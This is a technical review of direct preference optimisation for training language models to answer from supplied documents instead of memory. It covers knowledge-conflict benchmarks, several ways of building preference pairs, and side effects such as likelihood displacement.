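# Training language models to follow supplied documents by penalising their own from-memory answers: direct preference optimisation for context faithfulness and its side effects

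## Why models answer from memory, and how direct preference optimisation works

A language model that receives a document with a question can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. When the two agree, as they usually do, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. To make them conflict, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model answered "Germany", which is historically correct but contradicts the passage. A model with the same habit may also name last year's chief executive when the document names this year's. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey"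 despite both the retrieved passage and the user's instruction.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights alone, and its *closed-book answer* is the answer it gives when it is given a question but no document. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the document and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. *Context faithfulness* means answering in agreement with the supplied document, whether or not the document is true. It matters most in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a search component fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's prompt. People build RAG systems largely because the weights are out of date or never held the relevant facts, so a model that answers from its weights instead of the documents defeats the purpose.

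One remedy is to have the model answer a question twice, once with the document and once without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the document-based answer over the one from memory.

A model can be faithful to its context and still be factually wrong, as it would be if it answered "Taiwan" in the example above. Whether it should follow the document depends on the task. *Task Matters*, a study of conflicts across different kinds of task, finds that prompting strategies that increase reliance on context help when the answer should come only from the passage, but do harm when the task requires the model's own knowledge.

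In research on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, "faithfulness" instead means that the written steps reflect how the model really reached its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses DPO to train for that property, pairing the most faithful of several sampled chains with the least faithful. Its measures of "contextual" faithfulness mostly corrupt the written reasoning, while its measures of "parametric" faithfulness erase the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. Both then check whether the answer changes, not whether it agrees with a supplied document.

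### Why stored knowledge can win

Poor reading does not fully explain why models answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, so it could evidently find the answer in the text. When they replaced that answer with a different one, a model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with supporting passages, rarely gave the substitute more than half of the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases, and a model fine-tuned on news questions did so in up to 75 per cent. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version, which suggests that the conflict also caused errors other than falling back on memory. Across four versions of the same model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones fell back on memory more often. Bi and colleagues later saw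 a similar pattern in chat models, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed counterfactual passages less often than the 7-billion one.

Other studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tries to reconcile them. It reports that models ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time in the 2021 experiments, but followed it about 96 per cent of the time in a 2024 study that used fluent, purpose-written counter-evidence. The paper suggests that coherence explains the difference. When only one name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the old answer, and a model can detect the mismatch.

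Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. When shown one assertive sentence containing a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. When the conversation already contained the model's own closed-book answer, the rate fell to 85.1 per cent for Claude and 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. In that condition, all five models followed the document less often when the subject was better known. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's Wikipedia page views cut the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 per cent. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, fell from 84.6 per cent on the least-viewed subjects to 53.8 per cent on the most-viewed. Without its earlier answer in the conversation, its rate still fell from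 94.7 to 72.0 per cent.

So a current commercial model will usually accept a short, confident contradiction. Whether it keeps its own answer now depends more on how often it met the fact in training, whether its answer is already in the context, and how the prompt is worded. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the planted sentence between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, down from nearly 100 per cent. A single planted sentence is an easy case, though, and the same models may behave differently with several pages of retrieved text in which the relevant line sits among true statements about the same subject.

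Jeripity Venkata's review cites evidence that some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) mainly retrieve stored facts, while others mainly carry material from the prompt. Other work in the review traces errors to heads that should copy from the passage but fail to retain it during generation, and to feed-forward layers that overwrite it with stored facts. Models can also rely too much on the prompt. One study found that putting an irrelevant passage before the question made models drop their correct closed-book answer in over 60 per cent of cases.

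### Context-parametric inversion

Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good replies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) through tuning on three common datasets, and at intervals tested them on passages that contradicted well-known facts. The models' reliance on the passages rose at first and then fell, even though many instruction-tuning requests come with text to work from. For Llama 2, it rose from about 30 per cent to 60 per cent and then fell to around 35 per cent, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The peak often came well before the model had seen the whole training set once, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause. Explicitly telling the model to put the context first did not remove the decline.

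They then tested possible causes. One was that the model was memorising facts that clashed with the test passages, but when they removed every training example that named a country or capital, accuracy on counterfactual questions about capitals still rose and then fell. Another was that too few examples came with a text to read, but the pattern was essentially the same when they kept only those that did, around 30 per cent of the Alpaca dataset. The same decline appeared even on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

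Removing the examples whose passages were redundant did make a difference. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the context is an overview of his career, the model can answer correctly without using the context. Goyal and colleagues found such examples by measuring how well the model predicted the target answer with the context removed. When they discarded the most predictable quarter, reliance on context barely dropped.

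They explain this by the order in which a model learns. Early in tuning, examples the model cannot answer without the passage have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and push attention towards the context. Once the model has learned to handle them, most of the remaining loss comes from examples where the passage repeats what the model already knows, and it can reduce that loss further by relying on what it has memorised. They proved this for a simplified one-layer network, but for full-size models the filtering experiments are better evidence.

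The remedies that Goyal and colleagues tried worked only in part. Longpre and colleagues had earlier reported that training on passages with swapped answers cut memorised answers to negligible levels. When Goyal and colleagues added such passages to Alpaca, at 10 per cent of its size, reliance on context improved for altered biographies, which resemble the added data, but not for altered sayings. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD passages fell from 76 to 62 per cent. Updating only the weights that control attention helped on one of three conflict tests and could somewhat reduce benchmark performance.

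*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) identifies a related cause, reporting that instructions whose answers depend on supplied text are rare in all three tuning datasets it examines. The conference version finds this loss of context-awareness in tuned models when the prompt includes a chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and traces it to training examples whose replies make little use of what the user provided. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports a different effect in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, tuned on material from law, health, economics and psychology. More context during tuning raised accuracy when the test supplied supporting text, but generally lowered it when the test supplied no text or text that contradicted the correct answer. These models seem to have become more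 dependent on context, whereas Goyal and colleagues saw dependence fall. Both results can hold, because Goyal and colleagues followed a model through general-purpose tuning, while the 2026 study varied the amount of context from a single field. Together they show that fine-tuning does not always make models ignore documents.

If the redundancy account is right, ordinary fine-tuning has a weakness, because its loss depends on the probability of the correct words whether the model got them from the document or from memory. A loss that also penalises the from-memory answer could at least distinguish between the two sources.

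### The DPO loss

Preference training normally starts with people comparing pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model then generates answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure as complex and often unstable. It requires training several models and sampling from the language model throughout. The paper shows that a single classification loss on a fixed set of pairs can pursue the same objective.

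The argument is short. For a given reward $r(x,y)$, the model that best satisfies RLHF's objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by a constant, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

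$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, needs only the difference between two rewards, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute directly. On a logarithmic scale, the movement of an answer since the start of training is

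$$m(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss compares the movements of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The prompt is $x$, which in faithfulness training contains the document and the question. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the negative, the answer to penalise, is $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs with their prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

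The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The loss divides each answer's probability by the probability the reference model gives it, so it depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the negative's since training began. A long answer may be far less probable than a short one simply because it has more words, but that difference alone does not affect the loss.

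The coefficient $\beta$ comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the difference between the preferred and negative answers' changes in log-probability, measured from the reference model. If the preferred answer has doubled in probability and the negative has halved, that difference is about 1.39. The loss for the pair is then about 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$ and about 0.41 with $\beta=0.5$. A larger $\beta$ lowers the loss after a smaller shift, so the pressure to move further from the reference model fades sooner.

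Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms equal 0. Since $\sigma(0)=1/(1+1)=1/2$, the loss is $-\log(1/2)=\log 2\approx 0.693$ for any pair and any value of $\beta$. A run that starts at a different loss probably has a mistake in its reference model or in how it computes probabilities. During training, an average loss below 0.693 means the model has begun to separate the pairs in the intended direction.

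Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the negative's down, with a larger weight when the model currently orders the pair wrongly. The weight starts at one half for every pair and shrinks towards zero as the answers separate. In their experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss constrains only the gap between the answers, however, so both can become less probable while the gap widens, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

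DPO is attractive for faithfulness training largely for practical reasons. Bi and colleagues chose it over PPO because it learns from a fixed set of pairs, with no explicit reward model and no sampling during training. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who build their pairs in *SSFO* from the model's own answers with and without the document, cite the expense and instability of RLHF. A reward model would also be less useful here than in ordinary preference training, where it usually generalises from people's judgements. Here there are no such judgements, because a rule marks the document-based answer as preferred based on how it was generated. However, the evidence that DPO matches reinforcement learning comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who compared the two on tasks not built around knowledge conflicts (sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue), with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

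### The tests and how researchers score them

Most results on short answers use *span match*, which Tang and colleagues call span EM. It counts an answer as correct if any stretch of it exactly matches one of the reference answers. This is more forgiving than plain exact match, which fails a model for answering in a full sentence because the whole response must equal the reference. Span match can be too forgiving, since if the reference is "Taiwan", it would pass the reply "The passage has Taiwan, but the US fought Germany", even though that reply's answer is Germany.

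*NQ-Swap* applies the entity substitution of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions. It replaces the answer in each passage with a different person, place, date or organisation, and the correct response is the substitute. The swaps are automatic and somewhat rough. In samples that Longpre and colleagues checked by hand, people could recover the intended answer from 82 per cent of passages whose substitute came from the same dataset, against 91 per cent of the originals. Goyal and colleagues object that the software misses some mentions of the original answer, so a passage may contradict itself. A wrong response to such a passage does not clearly show that the model ignored the document.

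In *MemoTrap*, the prompt conflicts with a familiar phrase rather than a fact. The model is asked to give a well-known proverb a different ending. For example, one prompt asks for a quotation that begins "If you want a thing done right, do it" and ends in the word "right". A model answering from memory would write "yourself" instead. The altered sayings in Goyal and colleagues' experiments come from this test.

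Bi and colleagues built *ConFiQA*, a benchmark of counterfactual passages, for their DPO work. They drew facts about popular subjects from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a description around each fact, and replaced the key entity throughout. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 items. One set has questions about a single altered fact. Questions in the multi-hop set require a chain of two to four facts, one of which is altered, and in the multi-conflict set every fact in the chain is altered. In one multi-conflict item, the passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the US president, and the question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen.

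Bi and colleagues report two main rates. The *document-based rate* (their $P_c$) is the share of responses that match the passage's answer without negating it or also giving the original answer. The *from-memory rate* ($P_o$) is the share that match the original, factual answer. The *memorisation ratio*, which goes back to Longpre and colleagues, is the from-memory rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The rates on the single-fact questions before any faithfulness training were as follows.

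| Model | Document-based (%) | From memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 61.5 | 25.6 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 39.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 35.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 24.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 |

On the multi-conflict set, GPT-4o's document-based rate was 1.6 per cent. Some of the difference between these figures and the 98 per cent that Jeripity Venkata measured for GPT-5.5 comes from ConFiQA's design rather than two years of progress. ConFiQA uses subjects that appear often in training data, surrounds the false statement with accurate description, and gives no credit to a response that mentions both answers.

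The remaining two benchmarks test for side effects. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions, arranged in groups that add one constraint at each of five levels. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The consecutive-levels score (CSL) is the number of levels in a row that a model satisfies completely, counting from the first, averaged over the groups. In the original tests, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 3.3 and Llama 2 7B chat scored 1.9.

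*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the true reference answers, divided by the total it assigns to the true and false ones. When models write their own answers instead, "I don't know" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately.

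## How the preference pairs are built

DPO learns only from its training pairs, so the main design decision in faithfulness training is where to get the document-based and from-memory answers.

### Both answers from templates

The forerunner, Context-DPO (Bi and colleagues, December 2024), builds training pairs from the altered Wikidata facts in ConFiQA. Each fact is a *triple* of subject, relation and value, such as Kyiv, continent, Europe. Bi and colleagues collected 30,295 triples covering 41 relations. They alter a fact by replacing its value with another of the same type, so that Kyiv's continent becomes South America.

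The software then writes both answers from sentence templates, one for each relation. The preferred answer is "Kyiv is located in the continent of South America", and the negative is the same sentence ending in "Europe". For a question that needs several facts, the software fills in one template per fact and joins the sentences into a short chain of reasoning. In the preferred answer to the Bobby Moore question, Moore is a citizen of the United States and the head of state there is Željko Komšić. In the negative, Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom and the head of state there is Charles III. Training uses the standard DPO loss.

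The negative, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", is a database fact put into a fixed sentence. It stands in for a from-memory answer, though no model produced it. The preferred answer always agrees with the passage and the negative always contradicts it. Both have the same grammar and nearly the same length, so the conflicting fact is almost the only difference the model can learn from.

Templated answers imitate real from-memory answers imperfectly, though. Bi and colleagues print some real ones, and several explicitly reject the passage's claim. Given a text in which Hikaru Nakamura wrote *The Silmarillion*, Llama 3 8B replied that the author was J.R.R. Tolkien, "not Hikaru Nakamura". The template for authors would state only that the author is Tolkien. Using a template also assumes that the model remembers what the database holds. A model whose training data ended before September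 2022 would probably name Elizabeth II as the British head of state, and penalising "Charles III" would not directly lower the probability of that answer.

Some of the passages the model learns to follow are visibly garbled. Bi and colleagues swap in the false value only after GPT-4 has written the description, because a model asked to include a false value may ignore or contradict it. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the swap produced "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software matched the word "in" to India's country code. The film also became an "American Hindi-language" drama.

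### The model's own answers on both sides

Tang and colleagues do without templates, altered passages and GPT-4. In their method, SSFO (self-supervised faithfulness optimisation), the model being trained writes both answers:

1. Sample 900 questions, each with a passage, from MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries.
2. Give the model the passage and the question. The prompt tells it to work from the context, and to reply "I don't know" if it is not sure. Its reply is the preferred answer.
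3. Give the same model the question alone, with the same instruction about being unsure. Its reply, a closed-book answer, is the negative.
4. Discard empty replies, which include "I don't know", and train with DPO on the remaining pairs.

Tang and colleagues report about 800 training examples, compared with roughly 5,000 for Context-DPO. No one checks whether the preferred answer is correct or even faithful to the context. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the answer "silver", because a model that mixes memory with context may have done so when writing it.

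The two answers come from different prompts, but the loss scores both under the same one. With $c$ for the passage and $q$ for the question, the sampling is

$$y_w\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,q),\qquad y_l\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)$$

but in the loss the prompt $x$ is $(c,q)$ for both answers.

The model writes the negative without seeing the passage, but training penalises that answer with the passage in the prompt. This is essential to the method because penalising the answer given only the question would directly discourage the model from answering from memory when it has no document. With the passage included, training directly discourages that answer only when a document is available. However, the model uses the same weights in both cases, so the effect could still spread to questions without a document.

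Tang and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the wording. They trained on eight A6000 graphics cards in batches of eight pairs, so one pass through 800 pairs took about 100 updates. The learning rate rose to one millionth over the first ten steps and then stayed there. A variant, SSFO-λ, uses the same pairs but gives the negative more weight in the loss.

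Removing the "I don't know" replies affects what the model can learn. A pair is dropped if the model declined to answer the closed-book question, so the remaining questions lean towards subjects on which it gave an answer from memory. A pair is also dropped if the model declined with the passage in view, perhaps because the passage lacked the answer. The training set therefore contains no preferred answers in which the model says that the document is insufficient.

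Some of the same researchers extended the method into repeated rounds. In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 fresh MS MARCO items for each of five rounds. Each round starts with the SSFO contrast, which prefers an answer written with the passage over one written without it. A second step, which they run up to twice per round, compares answers from the updated model and its predecessor. Both models have the passage in the prompt, and the updated model's answer is preferred, so the rejected answer is no longer a closed-book one.

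The newer answer may not be the more faithful one, so Wang and colleagues use a separate model, HHEM-2.1-Open, to score how well the passage supports each answer. They keep a pair only if the preferred answer's score exceeds the negative's by a set margin. The margin rises from 0.2 in the first round to 0.4 by the third for the with-and-without pairs, and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the newer-against-older pairs. They train on the pairs with the largest margins first, and end the second step when an update no longer improves the model's evaluation score. The loss is DPO, or, in a variant called Att-REFO, a version of DPO that scales each pair by the model's attention to the context.

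REFO uses low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights, with a peak learning rate twenty times SSFO's. It also needs a detector that someone else has trained to recognise unsupported text, so it relies more on outside supervision than SSFO does.

### Preferred answers from elsewhere

A model's own answer from a passage may be mediocre, and three other methods take the preferred answer from a better source. They still use the model, or a weakened version of it, to produce the rejected answer.

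In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs from single sentences, because a long answer can mix faithful and invented sentences. Their method, GenDiE, trains Llama 3.1 8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with paragraph-length answers written by crowd workers. In the first round, each sentence of a reference answer is a preferred example. To produce the rejected example, the model writes its own next sentence from the question and the preceding part of the reference answer, without seeing the passages. Li and colleagues obtained 11,531 usable sentences from 3,414 questions whose passages contain at least part of the answer.

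In the two later rounds, the model writes both sentences in each pair with the passages in its prompt. It samples three candidate sentences at every step, producing a tree of possible answers, and scores each sentence by the average log-probability it assigns to the words. Li and colleagues pick the path through the tree that best matches the reference answer, then pair each sentence on that path with a lower-scoring alternative from the same branching point. Reference answers still guide the selection but no longer appear in the pairs.

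GenDiE does not use DPO. Its objective follows a method called odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which has no reference model. Training maximises

$$\log P(a)+\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(a)\,\big(1-P(a')\big)}{P(a')\,\big(1-P(a)\big)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the preferred sentence, $a'$ is the negative, $P$ is the average probability per word piece (a geometric mean), and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The fraction compares the odds of the two sentences. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sentence, so the objective rewards a rise in that sentence's own probability. The DPO loss contains no such term.

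*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) controls how wrong the negative is. It studies summaries and descriptions of data tables, where a typical error is a plausible addition. If a patient's record lists pneumonia and "antibiotics", a model may write that the patient received amoxicillin, a common prescription that is not in the record. The method fine-tunes a model on half of the training data. For the other half, the human-written reference text is the preferred answer, and the negative is generated by mixing two models. Each word piece comes with probability $\alpha$ from the original pre-trained model, which is given only the text so far, and otherwise from the fine-tuned model, which is also given the input. The resulting text is fluent but drifts from the source.

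Duong and colleagues trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and got similar results with ORPO. The blending weight $\alpha$ mattered more than the choice between the two methods. With a small $\alpha$, the negative was almost as good as the reference, and training lowered the probability of both until the model began to repeat itself. With a large $\alpha$, the negative was so obviously ungrounded that the model learned little beyond its earlier fine-tuning. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. SSFO's closed-book answers at least respond to the question, but SSFO has no setting to control how far they stray from the passage, which depends on what the model has already learned.

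A model can also misread a document it has been given. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, produce such errors by disabling retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy material from the prompt. They rank the heads with an existing detection procedure and set the attention weights of the top 100 to zero. In Llama 2 7B chat, this cut the share of supported sentences from 80 to 36 per cent, while disabling 100 other heads at random left it at 77. A hand count showed a similar mix of errors in the altered model's answers and in the intact model's unfaithful ones. Most often, the answer began with material from the documents and ended with invented material.

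Their method, RHIO, takes 5,677 questions with documents, has Llama 3.1 70B write the faithful answers, and has the damaged Llama 2 write the unfaithful ones. A control token marks each answer as faithful or unfaithful, and the model learns to write both kinds on demand through ordinary likelihood training, without DPO or any other preference loss. When the model is in use, the software gives it the faithful token and subtracts part of what it would predict under the unfaithful token. Unfaithful answers are therefore penalised only during generation, not during training.

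Huang and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of edited and self-generated negatives. They kept the faithful answers and changed how they made the unfaithful ones. Swapping names or relations in a good answer helped only slightly. Asking the model to write an unfaithful answer helped more, and disabling its retrieval heads helped most. With heads disabled, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 each produced answers that they learned more from than from the other version's. Disabling 150 heads worked less well than disabling 100, perhaps because the answers became incoherent.

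These results favour negatives that the model itself generates, but they do not establish that Context-DPO's negatives are worse. Huang and colleagues used long answers and a different loss, and they swapped in an arbitrary wrong name. Context-DPO swaps in the true name, which the model is likely to remember, so its negatives are closer to real from-memory answers.

### One question through the recipes

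Tang and colleagues illustrate their pairs with a question about how to clean a computer screen safely. The table below shows the pair that each of the six methods would build from that question. Only the SSFO row summarises real output. The other answers are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the passage recommends a dry microfibre cloth and warns against paper towels.

| Method | Preferred answer | Negative | Loss |
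|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, Context-DPO | Clean the screen with a sponge (after an edit to the passage) | Clean the screen with a microfibre cloth | DPO |
| Tang and colleagues, SSFO | Wipe gently with a microfibre cloth; no paper towels, kitchen towels or rags | Wipe gently with a soft, dry cloth or a microfibre cloth; avoid liquids and abrasives | DPO |
| Wang and colleagues, REFO, second step | Newer model: use a dry microfibre cloth, never paper towels | Older model, same prompt: use a microfibre cloth and avoid liquids | DPO |
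| Li and colleagues, GenDiE, first round | Next reference sentence: paper towels can scratch the screen | Next sentence without the passage: spray the cloth with glass cleaner | ORPO-style |
| Duong and colleagues, SCOPE | Reference answer: use a dry microfibre cloth | Blended text: use a microfibre cloth dampened with alcohol | DPO |
| Huang and colleagues, RHIO | Larger model: use a dry microfibre cloth, never paper towels | Damaged model: use a microfibre cloth, then polish with a paper towel | Likelihood with control tokens |

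Tang and colleagues give their own version of a Context-DPO pair for this question, with the microfibre cloth as the preferred answer and a paper towel as the negative. The pair has the right form but reverses the usual roles, since in Context-DPO the preferred answer is false, because the passage is false, and the negative is true.

### When the closed-book answer is right

In the SSFO row, both answers recommend a microfibre cloth. The closed-book answer is sensible and doesn't contradict the passage-based one. It lacks the warning about paper towels and adds one about liquids. Wang and colleagues illustrate REFO with a similar case, a question about moving pictures from a computer to an SD card. The passage explains how to take the card out of a camera and plug it into a card reader. The closed-book answer, which is the negative, is arguably more direct. It tells the user to connect the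 card, select the pictures and find the card on the computer.

Such pairs are likely to be common in SSFO, because MS MARCO passages are unaltered web text, mostly true, and similar to text the model was trained on. The "I don't know" filter probably makes them more common by removing many of the questions on which the model was unsure. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in instruction tuning, where a passage that repeats information the model can already supply from memory does little to train it to use the passage. In a preference pair, the loss still falls only if the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even when both are correct. Training pushes the probability of words that the answers share, such as "microfibre cloth", both up and down, so much of the net effect falls on whatever differs between them.

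Context-DPO avoids this by making every passage false, which guarantees a conflict but trains the model only on false documents. REFO instead filters the pairs with a scorer. This should remove many pairs whose answers agree, because if the passage supports both answers, both score highly and the margin is too small to keep the pair. Wang and colleagues tested the scorer by training on every pair from the first step, without filtering. Filtering gave faster and steadier improvement for Llama and Qwen but not for Mistral, where they suspect the threshold left too few pairs.

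Li and colleagues note that a model may answer both correctly and faithfully without the passages. Their filter measures how much easier a sentence becomes to predict once the passages are in the prompt. They keep a negative only if the passages help the reference sentence by a larger proportion than they help the negative. After one round, the filtered run scored 70.5 on a standard automatic measure of support, compared with 68.6 without filtering, and its recall of correct short answers was 43.1, compared with 42.8. These gains are small, and some of them may come from choosing more extreme pairs rather than removing bad ones, because the filtered run also used the least supported of six candidate sentences, while the unfiltered run picked two at random.

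### Style differences within a pair

Tang and colleagues argue that the two answers in each of their pairs do not differ in style, because the same model writes both in its usual style. They contrast this with Trust-Align, in which GPT-4 writes long preferred answers full of citations and a Llama model writes the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs can reduce the loss partly by writing longer answers and adding citations.

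Their own example does not fully support the claim. The preferred answer opens with "Based on the passages" and continues as a numbered list, while the rejected answer is a short paragraph that mentions no source. The prompts probably explain the difference. The prompt for the preferred answer begins with "Based on the following context", and models often echo such wording. The model wrote the rejected answer without a passage, so it had nothing to refer to.

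The opening matters because DPO works with the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose that the model, given a passage, begins with "Based" 30 per cent of the time and with "To" 60 per cent of the time. If training changes those figures to 90 and 5 per cent, and nothing else in either answer changes, the gap between the two movements is

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.30}-\log\frac{0.05}{0.60}\approx 1.10+2.48=3.58$$

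With $\beta=0.1$, the loss for the pair falls from 0.693 to about 0.53. These numbers are made up, but they show that a model can lower the loss considerably by changing its first word, without using the passage any differently.

Starting an answer with "Based on the passages" may itself encourage faithfulness, because the most natural continuation comes from the passages. But a model that had learned mainly the phrase would improve less on tasks that require only a name or date, and it might use the phrase when a user had asked for something else.

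One printed example cannot show how often the gap occurs. Counting the stock openings and comparing the lengths and layouts of the two sets of answers would be a simple check. Removing the openings, or asking for a one-sentence answer in both prompts, would take away the most obvious cue.

When the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, they are more likely to differ in ways other than faithfulness. In GenDiE's first round, crowd workers write the preferred sentences and a model writes the rejected ones. In RHIO, different models write the preferred and rejected answers, and one of the models has 100 attention heads switched off. Among the self-generated pairs, those in REFO's second step are the most closely matched. Both answers come from the same prompt and from two versions of the same model, so the prompt doesn't make either answer more likely to mention the passage.

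SSFO achieved about 85 per cent of its total improvement with 400 to 500 examples, and Tang and colleagues also credit the matched style for this efficiency. Their experiment varied only the number of pairs, so testing that explanation would require training on the same facts with the style gap widened or removed.

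## What the loss does to the model's own answers

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two answers, so a model can reduce it while both answers become less likely. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, with the passage in the prompt, the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −20 and the negative with −30. After training they stand at −24 and −60. Then

$$\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]=0.1\times[-4-(-30)]=2.6,\qquad -\log\sigma(2.6)\approx 0.072$$

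The preferred answer is now about 55 ($e^{4}$) times less likely than it was before training, even though the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.072.

The preferred answer's log-probability can also rise by at most 20, because it cannot exceed zero, while the negative's can fall without limit. If the negative's log-probability stayed where it was, the loss could not fall below about 0.127.

This fall in both answers, likelihood displacement, is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that describe DPO driving both probabilities towards zero, and Tang and colleagues saw both answers fall while training with SSFO. It seems odd at first, because the gradient contains an explicit upward push on the preferred answer:

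$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Both terms have the same positive weight $w$, but they change the same network. If the two answers depend on similar internal features, a step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred answer, sometimes by more than the first term raises it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this effect in a model with 410 million parameters and points out that two models can improve equally on this loss while redistributing their probability in quite different ways.

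### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities over all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A shift towards a rewording of the preferred answer would be benign. The room for benign displacement depends on how many acceptable answers a question has. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links the harm DPO can do in mathematics to the small number of correct answers there. A question that asks for one name leaves similarly little room, while a question about cleaning a screen leaves much more.

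To study the effect in a simple setting, Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" was less harmful. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to the same word with different capitals or spacing.

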